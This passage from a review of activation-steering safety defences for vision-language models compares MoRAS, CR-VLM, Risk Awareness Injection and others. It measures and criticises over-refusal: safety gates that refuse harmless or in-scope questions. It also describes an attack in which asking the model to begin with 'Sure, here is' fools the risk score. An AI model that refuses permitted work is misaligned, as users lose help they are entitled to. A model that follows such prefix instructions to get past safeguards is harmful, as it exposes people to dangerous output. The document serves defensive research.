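MoRAS has a lower average attack success rate than AutoSteer on all five models and a higher MM-Vet score on four. It lowers MM-Vet scores by at most 2.0 points relative to the unsteered model, or about four questions, which is too few to distinguish from chance. Its ScienceQA scores match the unsteered model's to the last digit on all five models. A tiny shift rarely changes which answer letter is most probable, so short answers usually stay the same.

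Part of this benefit comes from answering the original request. When Park and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer the version with the safety prompt and the description instead, the ASR on SPA-VL was about the same (7.1%, against 7.6% for the full method), but the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 28.6. That difference is only about four questions, so the ablation is consistent with the shift of the chair pictures towards refusal but is weak evidence by itself.

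MoRAS raised false refusals on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest, an increase of eight prompts, and from 23.4% to 27.7% on the harder OR-Bench prompts. Both increases are modest compared with AutoSteer's. But both sets contain only text, so they don't test the image description, where a mistake seems most likely. The model writes this description itself and is instructed to look for danger. If it mistakes a toy gun for a real one, the risk score will reflect that error. An accurate description may prevent some refusals, since correct captions removed much of the exaggerated-risk problem in the MOSSBench experiments.

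Attackers can manipulate the risk score because it depends on the first three tokens, and they can ask the model to begin with particular words. When Park and colleagues added an instruction to open with "Sure, here is" to the MM-SafetyBench requests, MoRAS's ASR on LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 2.6% to 28.9%. This was still the lowest rate among the defences they tested, and the undefended rate was 44.2%. Lowering the midpoint to compensate would also steer more harmless requests.

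Preparing MoRAS on LLaVA-1.5-7B took about 1.4 minutes, compared with 36 minutes for AutoSteer and almost eight hours for ASTRA. At run time, Park and colleagues found that on harmful requests the model writes about 22 tokens of description and three tokens for the risk estimate before an answer that averages 133 tokens. For a harmless question with a one-word answer, such as how many onions are on a board, most of the tokens would go to the safety check. ASTRA generates answers faster because it needs no extra text.

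### How graded strength changes the damage

A graded gate still raises false alarms, but it can make them less harmful, because the damage from steering is small at low strengths and then rises steeply. In the earlier fixed-strength tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the MM-Vet score fell by 1% at a strength of 0.25, 22% at 0.5 and 80% at 0.75. ScienceQA accuracy was 69.5% without steering and 68.6%, 65.5% and 3.0% at the same strengths.

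Suppose that 300 of the 495 false alarms among 9,900 harmless requests have a risk score of 0.5 and the other 195 score 0.75, and that another 400 harmless requests score 0.25, below AutoSteer's threshold. An on/off gate that forces a refusal loses all 495 answers and none of the 400. The table applies the MM-Vet losses to a graded gate instead.

| Risk score | Harmless requests | Share of usefulness lost | Equivalent answers lost |
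|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 300 | 22% | 65 |
| 0.75 | 195 | 80% | 155 |

The total is about 225, less than half the loss from the on/off gate. The scores are invented, and the example assumes that questions that trigger false alarms lose as much as typical MM-Vet questions. The saving depends on how many false alarms have middling scores. If all 495 scored above 0.9, grading the steering strength would save almost nothing.

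Harmful requests with middling scores also get weaker steering. On SPA-VL, a fixed strength of 0.5 let through far more attacks than 0.75 did. Grading the strength helps overall only if models start refusing harmful requests at lower strengths than harmless ones. Park and colleagues present one harmful and one harmless example for each of four models, and all four models refused the harmful request at a lower strength. InternLM-XComposer-2.5 refused the harmful one at 0.2 and the harmless one at 0.6, and Qwen-VL-Chat refused them at 0.6 and 0.8. The pattern is plausible, but one pair per model is too few to establish it.

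### A gate for topics that the operator chooses

CR-VLM, the method in *Steering to Say No*, lets an operator decide what a model should refuse. A school might allow only biology questions, for example. Those questions are in scope, and the model should refuse all other questions, even though these are harmless. A false refusal here means refusing an in-scope question.

The software finds a refusal vector by running each out-of-scope question twice, once alone and once followed by a fixed refusal such as "Sorry,", and taking the difference between the average activations. It adds the refusal text because many VLMs ignore an instruction to refuse a topic, so the activations under such an instruction contain little refusal. A small network then learns to change activations as the model runs. For out-of-scope questions, it learns to reproduce the original activation plus the refusal vector.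 For in-scope questions, it learns to return the activation unchanged, and training pushes the gate's probability of opening towards zero. A further loss term penalises any overlap between the average changes made to the two groups.

The developers trained each gate on 200 in-scope and 200 out-of-scope questions and tested it on the same number of each. The table gives the lowest and highest human-judged refusal rates across Idefics3, InstructBLIP and two sizes of LLaVA-1.5.

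| Allowed topic | Out-of-scope questions refused | In-scope questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA, biology | 94.0–95.0% | 0.0–0.5% |
| ScienceQA, physics | 83.5–99.5% | 0.0% |
| ScienceQA, geography | 89.5–94.0% | 0.0% |
| MMMU, maths | 82.5–97.0% | 6.0–10.5% |
| MMMU, art theory | 85.0–97.5% | 0.0–2.5% |
| MMMU, geography | 79.5–93.0% | 4.0–6.0% |

These are low false refusal rates for a gate that refuses most out-of-scope questions. A system prompt stating the rule did far worse. With maths as the allowed topic, it made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse 35.0% of the maths questions and only 18.0% of the others. The figures measure only refusals, not whether the answers to in-scope questions were still correct. School subjects are also easier to tell apart than harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, and the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. The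 rise in false refusals from nearly 0% on ScienceQA to as much as 10.5% on MMMU maths suggests the gate gets less reliable when the boundary is harder to learn.

The gate can be fragile. In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the term that penalises overlap led the model to refuse 80.5% to 100% of in-scope questions, which is close to constant steering, while out-of-scope refusals hardly changed. Such a large effect from one term is surprising because the training objective separately penalises any change to in-scope activations. For biology, the ablation's two refusal rates are identical to those the developers report elsewhere for a version without any protection against false refusals, so the ablation may have removed more than that one term.

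### Strengthening the risky parts of a picture

MoRAS and CR-VLM make one decision about how to steer each request. In *Risk Awareness Injection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each visual token, and they don't push the model directly towards refusal. They argue that a VLM can already refuse harmful content but fails to recognise it in images. In Qwen2-VL, visual tokens from images that got past its refusals were less similar to words for danger than tokens from images it refused, and the gap widened in later layers.

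Their method takes the model's own vectors for nine words or categories, such as violence, fraud and weapons. Before the first layer, it computes the cosine between each visual token and each of these vectors. Where the cosine s exceeds a threshold, it updates the token:

h_v′ = h_v + Σ s_k u_k/‖u_k‖,

where the sum runs over the matching categories k, and u_k is the vector for category k. A patch that shows a knife becomes slightly more similar to the word "weapons", and the model then decides for itself whether to refuse. Changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough for a strong defence, and changing more lowered the perception score on MME.

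The length of each added vector equals the cosine, which is 0.08 in one illustration, so its effect depends on the length of the visual token. The threshold also matters. A harmless photograph of a cook may have the same matching patches as a threatening one. The method strengthens them in both, so it relies on the rest of the request to keep the model from refusing the harmless one.

Performance on harmless images appears to fall very little. The MM-Vet score went from 60.1 to 59.9 on Qwen3-VL-8B, from 56.9 to 56.5 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 42.9 to 42.8 on LLaVA-1.6-7B. In a separate ablation with the same default setting, Qwen2.5-VL scored 55.81, which would make its loss 1.1 points. Either loss for Qwen2.5-VL is equivalent to fewer than three questions.

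Wang, Chen and colleagues gave every model the same safety system prompt during testing, but they do not specify whether this included the harmless tests. The prompt instructs the model to refuse if any part of the image or question relates to a list of unsafe categories, and otherwise to give a "safe, abstract, non-actionable" description of the image. If the harmless tests used this prompt, it could have caused false refusals and vague answers even in the unsteered model, and the small losses measure only the injection's additional effect. If they did not, the safety results and the harmless results describe two different systems. The unsteered Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.9, higher than the 52.6 that *SafeSteer* reports for the same model. This hints that the prompt was absent or did little harm, though scores from different laboratories are weak evidence.

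A fair test would compare the plain model, the model with the prompt, the model with the injection, and the model with both on the same harmless questions. The questions would include some that look dangerous, which MM-Vet and MME mostly lack.

The figures for the rival defences also look unreliable. On MM-SafetyBench, the ASRs for CoCA, ECSO, AdaShield and ShiftDC are 0.90, 0.92, 0.45 and 0.30 times the undefended rate in category after category, for all five models. The ASRs for Risk Awareness Injection itself are 0.153 times the undefended rate in every category on DeepSeek-VL-7B. On harmless inputs, ECSO lowers nine of the eleven MME scores by the same amount on Qwen3-VL-8B as on LLaVA-1.6-7B, to two decimal places. Cognition, for example, drops by 24.40 on both. Separate measurements are very unlikely to produce such regularities, so the claim that Risk Awareness Injection lowers harmless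 scores less than its rivals do needs an independent test.

### Predicting the response as well as the risk

A gate that decides only whether to refuse treats every risky request alike, but some call for a different reply. Someone who asks for legal or medical advice may need a careful answer and a suggestion to see a professional. *Learning to Steer* (2025) presents L2S, which uses a small network to predict a separate shift for each input. The paper compares L2S with adding one mean vector to every input, which blends the shifts for different replies. If the shift towards refusing were (4, 0) and the shift towards recommending an expert were (0, 4), their mean would be (2, 2), half of each.

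The developers tested LLaVA-1.5 on 1,531 requests from 12 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench. They used a safety classifier to score how unsafe each answer was, and a list of phrases to detect whether the answer told the user to consult a professional. The second measure counts a referral as a success whether or not the user needed one, so a model could score well by referring even harmless questions to a professional. The test therefore needs harmless requests alongside the risky ones.

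*ALTSTEER* (2026), which covers text models, identifies two weaknesses in existing methods: gates can be unstable across subject areas, and steering towards refusal tends to produce rigid refusals. Its own method steers towards refusal at the start of an answer, then shifts gradually towards a safe alternative. A user whose harmless request is wrongly flagged could still get some help. For a VLM, that would turn some false refusals into partial answers, which are less of a problem but would not show up in a count of refusals.
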